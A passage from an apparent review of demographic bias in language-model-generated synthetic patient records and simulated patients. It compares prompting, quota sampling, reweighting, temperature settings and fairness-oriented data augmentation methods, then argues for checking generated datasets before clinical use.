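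Trials of simulated patients have not measured whether users learn bias from them. *Embracing the Future of Medical Education With Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patients* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies, 23 of which tested simulated patients in practice. Only five of the 23 measured learning objectively, and most focused on user experience. A later review, *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education* (Li and Lebai Lutfi, 2026), examined the diseases, techniques, study designs and datasets in this field, but biased learning was not among its research questions.

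Studies that measure learning can find encouraging results. *Effect of Large Language Model–Powered Virtual Standardized Patients on History-Taking* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 168 Chinese medical students, 120 of whom chose to practise with simulated patients. In 40 matched pairs, students who practised scored 87.7 in an examination with human actors, compared with 83.7 for those who didn't. Because students weren't randomly assigned to practise, motivation may explain part of the difference. The examination tested what students asked and how well they communicated, but didn't test whether they expected certain diseases in certain groups.

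*Knowledge Acquisition, Case Discussion, and Engagement in Health Professional Students*, a randomised trial from September 2026, compared interactive virtual patients with written cases. Both groups of students studied the same case content, so any stereotype in it could not have shown up as a difference between them.

In *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills*, Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues (2025) point out that actors playing patients for students can't represent the full diversity of patients, and suggest that language models might cover more of it. Someone would have to specify that diversity, because the patients that models generate by default vary so little.

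Teachers could test whether students learn bias from the cases they study by randomly assigning them skewed or representative cases of the same diseases, then asking them to diagnose new patients who have the same symptoms but differ in race or sex. Such a trial would be fairly simple to run, but none appears to have been published.

### How strong is each link?

The grades below reflect how directly researchers have tested each step, not how serious the harm would be.

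| Step | Strength of evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biased generated text makes a model less accurate for some groups | Moderate | Controlled experiments show it, but mostly outside medicine, and the direction can vary |
| Repeated training widens the gap between groups | Moderate in closed loops, unknown in hospitals | The tests on text used biographies, and the medical evidence on patient groups comes from images |
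| Stigmatising wording changes a model's treatment decisions | Strong for test cases | All nine models shifted, and more phrases had a larger effect |
| Generated records contain enough of this wording to change decisions | Weak | Researchers have counted it in answers, not in records |
| Stereotyped cases distort students' expectations | Untested | Trials measured skills, knowledge and user experience |
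| Biased generated records harm real patients | Untested | No study appears to have followed the records through to care |

Docking and colleagues call for research that directly tests whether bias in generated cases changes clinical decisions and harms patients. Researchers could begin by training two versions of a hospital's prediction model, one on skewed records and one on corrected records, and running both in the background without showing doctors the results. Comparing the models' missed diagnoses by patient group would show how many patients each version put at risk, but not how many would be harmed, because a doctor might ignore a bad recommendation or catch the illness another way.

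## Correcting the mix of patients with prompts, quotas and weights

The simplest corrections leave the language model unchanged. A developer can reword the prompt, choose each patient's sex, age and race before the model writes the record, or give some records more weight afterwards. Rewording the prompt is the easiest of the three methods but the least reliable.

### Asking for realistic patients

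Naming the country in the prompt does little. Docking and colleagues specified a US population in every prompt and still found large racial gaps. Keough asked for answers based on "the statistical likelihood of symptoms" in each demographic group and named two official sources, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a national survey on drug use and health. The models still overstated depression by 2.8 to 5.5 points. The drug use survey was a poor choice because it doesn't use the PHQ-8 questionnaire, but the CDC runs the survey that supplied the real figures. Naming a source doesn't make a model look it up, and a model without a search tool has only what it learned in training.

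Xing and Gouliev told five models to follow the real distribution of races and avoid stereotypes, but the errors were still very large. The best model, GPT-4.1, had an average chi-square of 152 for 100 cases per disease. A model that gave all 100 patients the same race would score 150 if 40% of real patients belonged to that race. Xing and Gouliev didn't run the prompts without the instruction, so their results don't show whether it helped.

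Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, made that comparison with two small Google models. They generated 500 vignettes per condition, then repeated the test with an added sentence telling the model to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes about the condition.

| Condition | Model | Black patients, original prompt | Black patients, with added sentence |
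|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 64% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Gemma 2 2B | 85% | 71% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 84% |

The sentence helped each time, but most of the patients were still Black. Ahsan and Wallace give no real-world shares for comparison. Huang and colleagues use a figure of 18% for pre-eclampsia, which is related to the second condition.

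General instructions about diversity can also have side effects. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) reports a test of 47 models on medical exam questions. With such a prompt, 33.1% of answers mentioned demographics that weren't in the question, compared with 0.7% without it. The rate ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the wording. Only 0.7% of answers assigned a characteristic to the patient in the question, but 2.4% switched to a different option, nearly always a wrong one. Exam answers aren't patient records, but a developer who reuses a diversity prompt when summarising real notes should check for invented details.

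### Why stating the proportions may not work

A more precise prompt would give the model the target, for example that 52% of patients with hypertension are men. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this kind of request on GPT-4o with abstract options instead of patients. In 200 separate requests, they asked it to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It chose A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction affected the answer only by changing which option was more likely.

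They measured the error with the total variation distance between the target shares *p* and the actual shares *q*:

TV = ½ Σ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|

A TV of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap at all. If the model chooses A every time when the target is 70%, the TV is 0.3. The plain request had an average TV of 0.52 across five targets, some with more options. Seven variations, which included warning the model about its bias, showing it examples and asking it to reason step by step, all left the TV at 0.43 or more. But when GPT-4o was asked to write out the whole distribution in one answer, the TV was only 0.03.

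One of the failed variations had the model follow a sampling procedure that requires a random number, which GPT-4o can't reliably supply. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of requests. Five other model families also returned some numbers more often than others, so the problem isn't limited to GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

If the same happens with patient records, a model told that 52% of hypertension patients are men could generate only men. Docking and colleagues call for tests of explicit instructions like this, and of prompts that include the cases already written. Including earlier cases would at least give the model the information that, for example, the last nine patients were men. But it could also backfire, because Recasens and colleagues found that models tend to copy the mix in their examples.

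### Asking for several patients at once

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling to get around this problem. The prompt asks for several answers together, usually five, each with its probability. A model asked repeatedly for one joke about coffee tends to give the most typical joke each time, but a typical list of five contains different jokes. In creative writing, the output was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as with direct requests, and the method recovered about two thirds of the raw model's variety. More capable models benefited more. Quality dropped when the researchers asked for too many answers at once, so generating 1,000 patients might take 200 requests for five patients each, and those requests could still produce similar lists.

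The benefit of verbalized sampling may not come from the probabilities it asks for. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers to simple questions when asked for a plain list of up to 100 answers, and 87% with verbalized sampling. Llama 8B did about equally well either way.

A patient dataset needs particular proportions, so variety is also the wrong target. *Sample What You Say* (2026) makes this point about stated distributions in general. Only 11% of real lupus patients are men, so a set that was half male would be more varied but less realistic. Developers should not rely on the probabilities that a model supplies either, since Chen and colleagues found that models' rankings of groups bore little relation to real prevalence. Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on poems, stories, dialogue and maths problems, among other tasks,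 but there seems to be no published test of it on the demographics of clinical vignettes.

### Drawing the patient before writing the record

In quota sampling, an ordinary program chooses each patient's age, sex and race instead of leaving the choice to the language model. The program draws these from a reference table and puts them in the prompt, and the model writes a record for, say, a 71-year-old Hispanic woman with hypertension. The program can also fill an exact count for each group instead of drawing at random, which removes chance variation in the groups' shares.

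The program has to draw each patient's attributes together, as one row of the table. In the invented hospital from earlier, half the patients are women and 40% are 65 or over, but more than half of the older patients are women. The table shows what happens if the program draws sex and age separately.

| Group | Real share | Share with separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| Women 65 and over | 24% | 20% |
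| Women under 65 | 26% | 30% |
| Men 65 and over | 16% | 20% |
| Men under 65 | 34% | 30% |

The totals for each sex and each age group are still correct, so checking one attribute at a time would not reveal that a sixth of the older women are missing. Other combinations produce more obvious errors. If the program drew sex and pregnancy separately, some pregnant patients would be men.

Often no published table covers every attribute at once. A developer can combine two smaller tables, such as age by sex and race by sex, but only by assuming that age and race are unrelated within each sex.

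The model may also fail to return a usable record for the patient it was given, so the program has to check each record and retry if it is unusable. In one half of Keough's study, GLM-4.7 needed 6,141 calls to fill 3,600 places. The program retried only after refusals, broken formatting or missing questionnaires. Because retries didn't depend on the scores, they couldn't directly favour milder or sicker patients. Any difference in refusal rates between groups would still be worth reporting.

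*Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* takes the symptoms, as well as the demographics, from real assessments. The researchers sampled 50,000 of the 3.2 million assessments that a German medical on-call service and its emergency contact points recorded in a year, and grouped similar ones into 514 clusters. They built one representative case for each cluster from its real answers and used a language model only to turn those answers into prose. Each vignette's weight is the size of its cluster.

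The weighted set came close to the real patients but still over-represented women by 13.5% and people aged 14 to 49 by 8%. This probably happened because each cluster has only one representative. If 60% of a cluster are women and its representative is a woman, the whole cluster counts as female. A developer could avoid this by writing several vignettes per cluster, in proportion to its members.

### Weighting the records afterwards

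If the records already exist, a developer can count some of them more heavily than others. Each record's weight is its group's real share divided by its generated share:

*w* = real share / generated share

For hypertension, Qwen-14B generated records for 973 men and 17 women, plus 10 patients of unstated sex who have to be left out. Men make up 98.3% of the remaining 990 records, compared with 52.2% of real patients, and women make up 1.7%, compared with 47.8%.

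- Each man's record gets a weight of 0.522 / 0.983 = 0.53.
- Each woman's record gets a weight of 0.478 / 0.0172 = 27.8.

The weighted shares now match the real ones exactly, but nearly half of the dataset rests on 17 records. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted records that would give an average of similar precision:

*n*(effective) = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²

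Here the weights add up to 990 and their squares to about 13,447, so the effective sample size is 990² / 13,447, or about 73. This means the developer's 990 records hold roughly as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. A single odd record can also badly distort the results. If one of the 17 women has a rare complication, that complication will appear in 2.8% of the weighted dataset and in 6% of the women.

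Weighting works much better when the gap is small. Yi-34B's multiple sclerosis records had nearly the right sex ratio, with 777 women and 215 men, and after weighting those 992 records carry about as much information as 988 unweighted ones. Qwen-14B generated no women at all among its 1,000 patients with colon cancer or its 1,000 with multiple myeloma, so weighting can't correct the sex ratio in those records. Since generating records takes little effort, it is usually better to ask the model for more women with hypertension than to give more weight to the 17 it wrote. Raising women's share to 47.8% while keeping all 973 men would take 874 more women.

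### What the right mix leaves wrong

Quotas and weights based on demographics change only the first of the three factors that describe a set of records. With "ref" for the reference population and "gen" for the model's output, the corrected dataset follows

P(*g*, *x*, *y*) = P_ref(*g*) × P_gen(*x* | *g*) × P_gen(*y* | *x*, *g*)

Even when the mix of patients is correct, the model still generates the symptoms within each group and their links to outcomes. Keough fixed every patient's demographics in the prompt, as a quota does, and the depression scores were still too high. Correcting the mix can even make the average score less accurate. Generated low-income patients scored about 5.5 points too high and high-income patients about 2.8. In a dataset of these two groups, raising the low-income share from 20% to a correct 40% would increase the average error from 3.3 to 3.8 points.

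Jang and colleagues found the same limit in opinion surveys. They had GPT-4o answer 100 questions as simulated Americans and compared the answers with real ones. Basing the simulated people on the actual respondents, with their real combinations of race, sex, age, education, income and party, did not reduce the error, which was 0.48, compared with 0.46 for a general set of simulated people. In a smaller test that repeated each question 50 times, 57% of person-question pairs produced the same answer every time. A quota can therefore produce the right number of elderly women but give them nearly identical histories.

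When the researchers shuffled the answer options and rephrased the question, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.36, and the differences between Democrats and Republicans came closer to the real ones. Changing only spacing, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect. The researchers haven't tested prompt variation on long or structured documents such as patient records, but trying it costs nothing extra.

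### Subtracting each group's average error

If the depression scores of one group are 4 points too high on average, a developer might subtract 4 from each score. This corrects the average but not the shape of the distribution. Keough's generated cisgender patients already included no severe cases, and after the subtraction none would score above 15.

Subtracting a fixed amount from each group's scores also can't correct differences in how symptoms go together, because it leaves the correlations within each group unchanged. In the generated data, tiredness and feelings of worthlessness had a correlation of −0.23 among low-income patients and −0.03 among high-income ones. Keough picked this pair because it differed most, so the exact figures should be treated with caution, but the overall difference in symptom patterns between the two groups was far larger than chance would produce.

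Rescaling the scores has a similar problem, because no single multiplier would correct both income gaps. The generated gap between low- and middle-income patients was about three times the real one, while the gap between middle- and high-income patients was about 1.4 times the real one.

Correcting for one attribute at a time also misses the effects of combinations, by up to about 0.4 points in Keough's data. The direction of the error changes with income, with transgender women scoring lower than predicted at high incomes but higher at middle incomes. Fitting a separate correction to every combination would solve this if real figures existed for each, but those figures don't exist for transgender patients.

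A correction also applies only to the model it was fitted on, because the four models differed widely in how much they raised or lowered each group's scores. It may stay reasonably accurate for that model over time. When Keough repeated 12 of the profiles eight months later, their average scores had changed by only 0.23 points.

### Changing the temperature

Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each word. The model gives every option *k* a score *z*ₖ, and the temperature *T* determines how the scores become probabilities:

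P(*k*) is proportional to exp(*z*ₖ / *T*)

Lowering the temperature makes the most likely output even more likely. If a model would make 70% of patients female at a temperature of 1, it would make 84% female at 0.5 and all of them at 0. Developers often choose a low temperature to get repeatable results, but this exaggerates the skew in the mix of patients.

Keough tested the effect on 12 patient profiles, with 30 responses per model at each setting. The table shows how often two responses to the same prompt fell into different severity bands.

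| Model | Default setting | Temperature 0 | Profiles with one repeated total at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 2% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23% | 4% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25% | 9% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 41% | 38% | 0% |

In about a third of the 48 combinations of model and profile, the total repeated at temperature 0 lay outside the middle half of that model's default totals. In 15 of the 48, the default totals fell on both sides of the threshold for treatment. Keough reports that temperature 0 put each of these cases on one side, with no sign that it was borderline.

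Raising the temperature makes the output more varied, but rarely enough to correct the mix. For some of Jang and colleagues' targets, the favoured option's score was 14 points above the next one. A 70:30 split between two such options would require a temperature of about 17, but the interface they used allows a maximum of 2. In their survey test, a temperature of 1.5 reduced the error by only 0.015, compared with 0.112 from rephrasing and reordering the questions. A higher temperature also makes unlikely words more likely, including wrong drug names and impossible doses.

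## Adding records for small groups and building fairness into the generator

Quotas and weights correct the mix of patients, but a prediction model trained on real records still has only a few examples from a small group. A developer can use a generator to add records for that group, and can also try to build fairness into the generator through its prompt or training. Most studies of these methods report gains, but the gains are hard to interpret because extra records can help for reasons unrelated to how accurately the generator represents the group.

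### Balance and new information

In the earlier example, the blood marker averages 4 in sick men and 2 in sick women. The table shows the effect of each kind of record the developer could add to raise women's share of the training records from 5% to half.

| Records added for women | Cut-off | Sick women caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.92 | 53% |
| Copies of the real women | 1.33 | 75% |
| Perfect generated women | 1.33 | 75% |
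| Generated women whose marker averages 3 when they are sick | 1.66 | 63% |
| Generated women who resemble sick men, averaging 4 | 1.96 | 52% |

Copying women's existing records works as well as adding records from a perfect generator, because the whole gain comes from balancing the data. Once women make up half the records, the model's cut-off has to work for them too. A generator that makes women's records too much like men's loses more than half of that gain, and a bad enough generator gives slightly worse results than adding no records.

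Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, prove a general version of this. With a perfect generator and unlimited data, adding records to a group is equivalent to giving the group more weight. With an imperfect one, they compare a classifier trained on fully balanced data with the best possible classifier, counting each combination of group and outcome equally:

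error ≤ lowest possible error + 2ε

ε is the generator's error in each combination, weighted by how many records the developer adds there. The smallest groups need the most generated records, so mistakes about them count most. Full balance may not close the gap between groups either. In the blood marker example, the balanced model still misses a quarter of sick women but almost no sick men.

Copying has an obvious limit. If the data include only ten sick women, their average marker has a margin of error of about 0.6, and a thousand copies won't narrow it. Nor will a generator trained only on the same records, because everything it writes depends on those records and random numbers. If θ is the truth about the group, *D* the real data and *S* the generated data, then

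I(θ; *S*) ≤ I(θ; *D*)

where I is the amount of information that the data carry about θ. An LLM can escape this limit because its output also depends on *K*, what it learned from its training text:

I(θ; *S*) ≤ I(θ; *D*, *K*)

This is the best theoretical reason to prefer an LLM to weights or older generators, and Ma and colleagues make the same point about pretrained generators. But *K* helps only if it is right about the group, and the results from Chen and colleagues give reason to doubt that it is.

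Even when generated records add no new information, they can also make a prediction model less sensitive to the quirks of a few patients. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) finds that they can do no more than this when the prediction model has the right form for the data. When the form is wrong, changing the balance of the records can improve how the model ranks patients, but adding more records doesn't always help more. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, methods that create new records between similar real ones generally reduced unfairness more than weighting did, although the results became unstable when a group was extremely small.

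### Extra patients from GPT-4

A student poster for the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) makes the case for an LLM. Smolyak, in *LLM-Based Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Health Equity*, reports that records from GPT-4 can improve predictions for small groups, even compared with reweighting. The full study is more cautious. Smolyak, Welivita and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Equity in Health Modeling with GPT4-Turbo Generated Synthetic Data*, used four steps:

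1. They drew 1,000 white patients and 100 Asian, Black or Hispanic patients as training data.
2. They put 20 real patients from the smaller group in a prompt, making sure that each outcome occurred at least once.
3. They asked GPT-4 Turbo for ten new patients at a time from that group and added these to the training data.
4. They trained a simple prediction model and tested it on the remaining real patients.

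They repeated this 25 times for each of 17 combinations of group and outcome. Nine came from MIMIC-IV, the records of a Boston hospital, and eight from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed volunteers for decades. They measured performance by AUROC, a score where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

GPT-4's records gave the best score in 13 of the 17 combinations, including all nine from MIMIC-IV. However, seven of those nine gains over the original data were below 0.01. The changes in Framingham were larger. The score for predicting coronary heart disease in Hispanic participants rose from 0.68 to 0.79, but scores for Black participants fell for all three outcomes. These figures are uncertain because Framingham has only 215 Hispanic and 170 Black participants. After 100 were used for training, about nine Hispanic and seven Black participants with coronary heart disease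 remained for testing, and repeating the experiment reuses the same people.

Balancing the groups can't explain the MIMIC-IV gains, because giving the smaller group more weight lowered the score in all nine cases. If weights make 100 patients count as much as the other 1,000, the effective sample size drops from 1,100 to about 364, and the model overfits to those 100.

Knowledge of the group doesn't explain the gains well either. Smolyak and colleagues also tried a prompt that named no group and drew its 20 examples from all patients. It did better than the group-specific prompt in seven of the 13 successful combinations, and the two differed by less than 0.01 in 14 of the 17 combinations. The Black patients that GPT-4 generated for MIMIC-IV were no closer to real Black patients than to real white ones. The gains probably came from general medical knowledge, such as which patients tend to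 return to hospital, or from the steadying effect of more records.

Even so, in the MIMIC-IV tests, adding the generated records helped roughly as much as adding another 100 real patients. When the researchers repeated the tests with 200 real patients from the smaller group, scores were lower in five of the nine cases than they had been with 100 real patients plus group-specific GPT-4 records. The differences were small, and doubling the number of real patients had itself added little.

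### Balancing patient histories by group and outcome

Theodorou, Danek and colleagues (2025), in *Improving medical machine learning models with generative balancing for equity and excellence*, present FairPlay, which needs far more real data. It uses HALO, a model with the same kind of design as an LLM but trained on patients' medical codes instead of general text. Everything HALO knows about a group therefore comes from the hospital records. FairPlay works as follows:

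1. A program turns each patient's history into a sequence of visits, with diagnoses and laboratory results, and puts labels for the outcome and the patient's group at the start.
2. HALO trains on these sequences.
3. The program counts the patients in each combination of group and outcome. If the largest has *m* patients and another has *n*, HALO writes *m* − *n* new ones for the smaller combination.
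4. The developer adds these to the real records and trains the usual prediction models.

Theodorou and colleagues tested FairPlay on predicting death in hospital, using about 165,000 records from eICU and 190,000 from MIMIC-IV. They measured performance by F1, which is high only if a model catches most deaths and raises few false alarms. Averaged over five types of prediction model, F1 rose from 0.376 to 0.457 in eICU (up 21.5%) and from 0.296 to 0.329 in MIMIC-IV (up 11.1%).

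Those headline gains come from a test that ignored demographic groups and only added patients who died. In the eICU data, 8.8% of patients died, so a model trained on the real data rarely predicts a risk above 50%, the usual cut-off for an alarm. Adding enough deaths to match the number of survivors multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 10.4, so a patient whose true risk is 10% gets a prediction of 54%. In principle, a hospital could raise the same alarms by training on its real data alone and lowering the cut-off to about 9%.

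The comparison didn't include a lower cut-off, but Theodorou and colleagues report that AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, held steady, so the models became no better at telling which patients were at higher risk. Theodorou and colleagues see it as an advantage that hospitals using FairPlay don't have to adjust cut-offs. But the predicted risks are now too high, which matters if doctors see the percentages.

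Discarding survivors until the outcomes were balanced raised F1 in eICU to 0.442, achieving about four fifths of FairPlay's gain. But in MIMIC-IV it cut F1 to 0.109, and no other method improved on the original data there by more than 0.002. The improvement also depended on the prediction model. In eICU, F1 rose from 0.272 to 0.487 for random forests, but only from 0.490 to 0.513 for XGBoost, the strongest model on the original data.

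In further tests, FairPlay also balanced demographic groups. The table shows the ratio of F1 in the smaller groups to F1 in the largest group, where 1 means equal performance.

| Attribute | Original data | FairPlay | Closest to 1 among the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.77 | 1.04 | 0.96 (discarding records) |
| Sex | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 (discarding records) |
| Race | 1.22 | 1.20 | 1.08 (separate models) |
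| Insurance | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.01 (SMOTE) |

SMOTE is an older method that creates records between similar real ones. Only FairPlay improved both this ratio and a second measure of inequality for all four attributes, and it did so without lowering overall performance. The improvement was large for age but very small for race and insurance. Theodorou and colleagues also checked pairs of attributes, such as age with sex, and F1 rose for every pair. They left out groups that made up less than 1% of patients, such as children, although these groups most need extra records.

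### What older generators could do

Researchers were generating extra records for small groups before they used general-purpose LLMs to do it. *Generative AI Mitigates Representation Bias and Improves Model Fairness* (Micheletti, Marchesi and colleagues, 2023) introduced CA-GAN, which is a GAN like HealthGAN. CA-GAN learns from the records of all patients, each labelled with the patient's group, then generates new records only for the smaller group until the two groups are equal in size.

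The journal version, *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness* (Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues, 2025), reports results for predicting high blood lactate, a danger sign, in patients with sepsis. Adding generated records of Black patients raised AUROC for real Black patients from 0.569 to 0.620 and lowered it for white patients from 0.652 to 0.643. The gap shrank from 0.083 to 0.025, with about 15% of the narrowing due to worse predictions for white patients. This test compared the augmented data only with the original data, so giving existing records more weight or copying them might have worked as well.

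In another test, Marchesi and colleagues removed 80% of the women's data, trained CA-GAN on what was left and used its output to train a network that forecasts patients' measurements. On real women, the network's median error was 4.78 when trained on the reduced real data, 3.19 when trained on generated records alone and 3.29 when trained on the full real data. CA-GAN can't have recovered the information in the removed records. It probably learned patterns that women share with men and used them to generate enough examples for the forecasting network, which needs many. The benefit depends on women resembling men in whatever the model predicts.

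*MedEqualizer* (Salarian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, the tendency of generators to lose small groups. It finds every combination of age, race and sex with fewer than 150 real records and uses a GAN to generate enough synthetic records to bring each one up to 150. It discards synthetic records that fall outside the range of the real data, and batches that a classifier can easily tell from real records. It then retrains the GAN on the enlarged dataset.

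The number of combinations within about 10% of their real share rose from 31 to 44 with a generator called MedGAN, and from 22 to 31 with another, CTGAN. With HealthGAN it started at 25, but the paper gives the final number as 47 in one place and 38 in another. Salarian and colleagues did not train a prediction model on the output, so they show only that the shares improved. Two of the three GANs also had to learn each small combination from its own few records alone.

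An LLM has practical advantages over these methods. It can follow a quota directly, work from as few as 20 examples and write notes as well as tables. Its general medical knowledge, which the older generators lacked, may also fill in links that a small sample can't show. But unlike those generators, an LLM may also pass on stereotypes from the web.

### Asking for fair records

The other approach puts fairness into the model's instructions. *FairTabGen* gives GPT-4o 200 real MIMIC-IV records and a prompt that assigns each column a causal role. Race is the sensitive attribute, a hospital stay of more than four days is the outcome, and age and sex are background influences on the outcome. Another 23 clinical features are possible ways for race to affect the outcome. GPT-4o then writes records 100 at a time, with instructions to mirror the examples "in causal fairness" and make the records as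 diverse as possible.

The researchers trained XGBoost on the generated records and tested it on real patients. They measured how much its predictions changed when they flipped a patient's race, and how much the rate of positive predictions differed between Black and white patients. The table also includes a simpler alternative from the paper's results, logistic regression trained on real records.

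| Training data and model | AUROC | Change when race is flipped | Difference in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records, XGBoost | 0.851 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| Generated records, XGBoost | 0.644 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Real records, logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The paper gives the improvement on the first fairness measure as 50%, but these figures make it 40%. Accuracy fell severely. Weak predictions can also look fair on both measures, since a model that predicted the same thing for everyone would score a perfect zero. Logistic regression on real records was much more accurate and didn't respond to race at all, so a developer with access to the real data could have gained more by changing the prediction model.

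GPT-4o also changed the racial mix. Black patients were 18.2% of the real records and 49.0% of the generated ones, while the sex ratio barely changed. The prompt didn't ask for equal numbers, but its request for diversity may have had that effect, which would mean an instruction can override a model's tendency to copy the mix in its examples. The even split might suit a training set, but with a gap of about 31 percentage points, the records don't represent the hospital's patients well. The researchers then applied four standard corrections, such as weighting records or removing race, and report that overall fairness improved by 10%.

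Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani (2025), in *FAIRCAUSESYN*, use a similar prompt but check the output before accepting it. They start from the records of 299 patients with heart failure and select representative examples for an LLM to imitate. The sensitive attribute is sex, and the outcome is death. A program tests each batch for fairness and similarity to the real data, and the prompt changes until a batch passes.

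Their best-known result, a 70% reduction in bias, covers only the direct effect of sex, which is the part that doesn't act through age or clinical features. It holds only if the developer also uses a prediction method designed to be causally fair. The table gives the direct effect in percentage points, where zero is ideal.

| Prediction model | Trained on real records | Trained on generated records |
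|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | +0.6 | −2.9 |
| Causally fair model | −0.7 | −0.2 |

With the causally fair model, the effect shrinks from 0.7 to 0.2 points, a reduction of about 70%. With an ordinary model, the generated records make the effect nearly five times as large. A hospital that trained an ordinary model on the data would therefore increase the bias it wanted to remove.

The generated records also lost a link that may be real. In the original data, sex had an indirect effect on death of −4.7 points through features such as heart function and blood results. In the generated data, this effect was almost zero. This is an improvement on fairness measures, but if heart failure does differ between men and women in these ways, the records have become less accurate. Nagesh and colleagues report no accuracy figures for their prediction models, so the effect on their accuracy is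 unknown. They also seem to have tested the fairness of models trained on generated data using generated data, not data from real patients.

### Tests at another hospital

None of these studies tested its predictions at a hospital outside its own database. Kumar and Rose (2026) did, using older methods, in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*. To predict deaths among patients hospitalized with heart failure, they trained some models on MIMIC-IV and others on earlier Stanford patients, then tested them all on later Stanford patients. They compared weighting, copying, SMOTE and CTGAN, using each to bring every known racial group up to the size or weight of the largest.

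No method consistently raised AUROC within racial groups, and some lowered it. With the cut-off kept at 50%, CTGAN raised the share of deaths that Stanford-trained models caught by 4 to 13 percentage points in some groups. That gain disappeared when Kumar and Rose chose the cut-off for accuracy, which supports the suspicion that such gains often come from changing how readily a model flags patients. Weighting and copying helped one type of model even with the chosen cut-offs, by up to 15 percentage points for some groups.

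Their data also show how few records a generator may have for a small group. The MIMIC-IV training data had 29,614 hospital stays by white patients and 45 by Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. About six of those 45 stays (13%) ended in death. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 26%. A generator that expanded the group to 29,614 stays at the same death rate would produce about 3,850 deaths based on those six. At Stanford, the group's death rate was 3 to 4%.

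Research on medical images has included more external testing. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) trained classifiers on synthetic X-rays first and tested them on four collections of real X-rays. Performance improved for all eight combinations of sex and age in every collection. But in the MIMIC collection, the gap between the best and worst combinations of sex and race stayed at 0.149, so extra data can help every group without narrowing the gap between them.

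The table compares the studies of patient records.

| Method | Main gain | Cost or catch | Fairness measured on | Combinations of attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo records | Best score in 13 of 17 tests | Worse for Black Framingham participants | Real patients, same source | No |
| FairPlay | F1 up 21.5% and 11.1% | No better at ranking patients by risk | Real patients, same databases | Yes, in pairs |
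| FairTabGen | Effect of flipping race down 40% | AUROC down from 0.851 to 0.644 | Real patients, same hospital | No |
| FairCauseSyn | Direct effect of sex down 70% | Bias rises with an ordinary model | Apparently its own generated records | No |
| MedEqualizer | More groups near their real share | No prediction test | Its own generated records | Yes, age, race and sex |
| CA-GAN | Racial gap down from 0.083 to 0.025 | Slightly worse for white patients | Real patients, same hospital | No |
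| SMOTE and CTGAN | Nothing consistent | Sometimes worse than no change | Real patients, including at another hospital | No |

### Can a model write useful patients from a group it barely knows?

Generated records can help a small group if it resembles patients the model has learned more about. This seems to be how CA-GAN's generated women and GPT-4's generic patients helped. But a small group needs its own records most when its illness differs from other patients', and then what the model has learned from those patients can mislead. Simulations by Kumar and Rose show this tension. When features predicted the outcome in the same way in both groups, every method only added noise. When the groups differed, weighting, copying and SMOTE improved AUROC for the smaller one, while CTGAN, the only method that had to learn to generate new patients, helped much less.

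No study here shows that an LLM contributed accurate knowledge about a particular group. A direct test would start with a large group, hide most of its patients and train the same prediction model on five datasets:

- the reduced real data
- the same data with weights
- the reduced data plus generic generated patients
- the reduced data plus group-specific generated patients
- the reduced data plus the hidden real patients

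If the group-specific patients outperformed both the weights and the generic patients, and brought the results closer to those from the hidden real patients, the LLM would have added accurate information about the group. Smolyak and colleagues have already run versions of the first four comparisons. MIMIC-IV includes more than 92,000 Black patients, so researchers could hide and restore thousands of their records, testing the LLM against far more than another 100 real people.

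## Deciding whether generated data is fit for clinical use

None of the corrections described so far is reliable enough to make generated records safe without a test, so somebody has to decide whether a particular dataset is good enough for a particular job. The case for checking its fairness first has four premises:

1. Generated records often misrepresent some groups, and the errors vary by model and disease, so good results for one dataset are a poor guide to the next.
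2. People who read single records, or look only at an overall accuracy score, usually miss these errors.
3. Models and clinicians who learn from the records can repeat the errors with real patients.
4. Finding the errors before use costs less than leaving them in.

If these are true, whoever releases the data should check it first, and check harder where a mistake could do more harm.

The audits support the first two premises well. The third is weaker, because nobody has followed generated records all the way to a patient's care. Since nobody has looked for the harm that the check guards against, the fact that it hasn't been seen is not a good reason to skip the check. Hospitals also test new equipment without waiting for it to injure someone.

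An obvious objection to the fourth premise is that checks take time, and delaying a useful tool can also harm patients. A rough calculation shows when the delay is worth it. Let *p* be the probability that a dataset has a serious flaw, *h* the harm that a flawed tool does each month and *T* the number of months before anyone notices. Let *b* be the good that a sound tool does each month and *d* the number of months the check takes. The check is worthwhile if

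*p* × *h* × *T* > *b* × *d*

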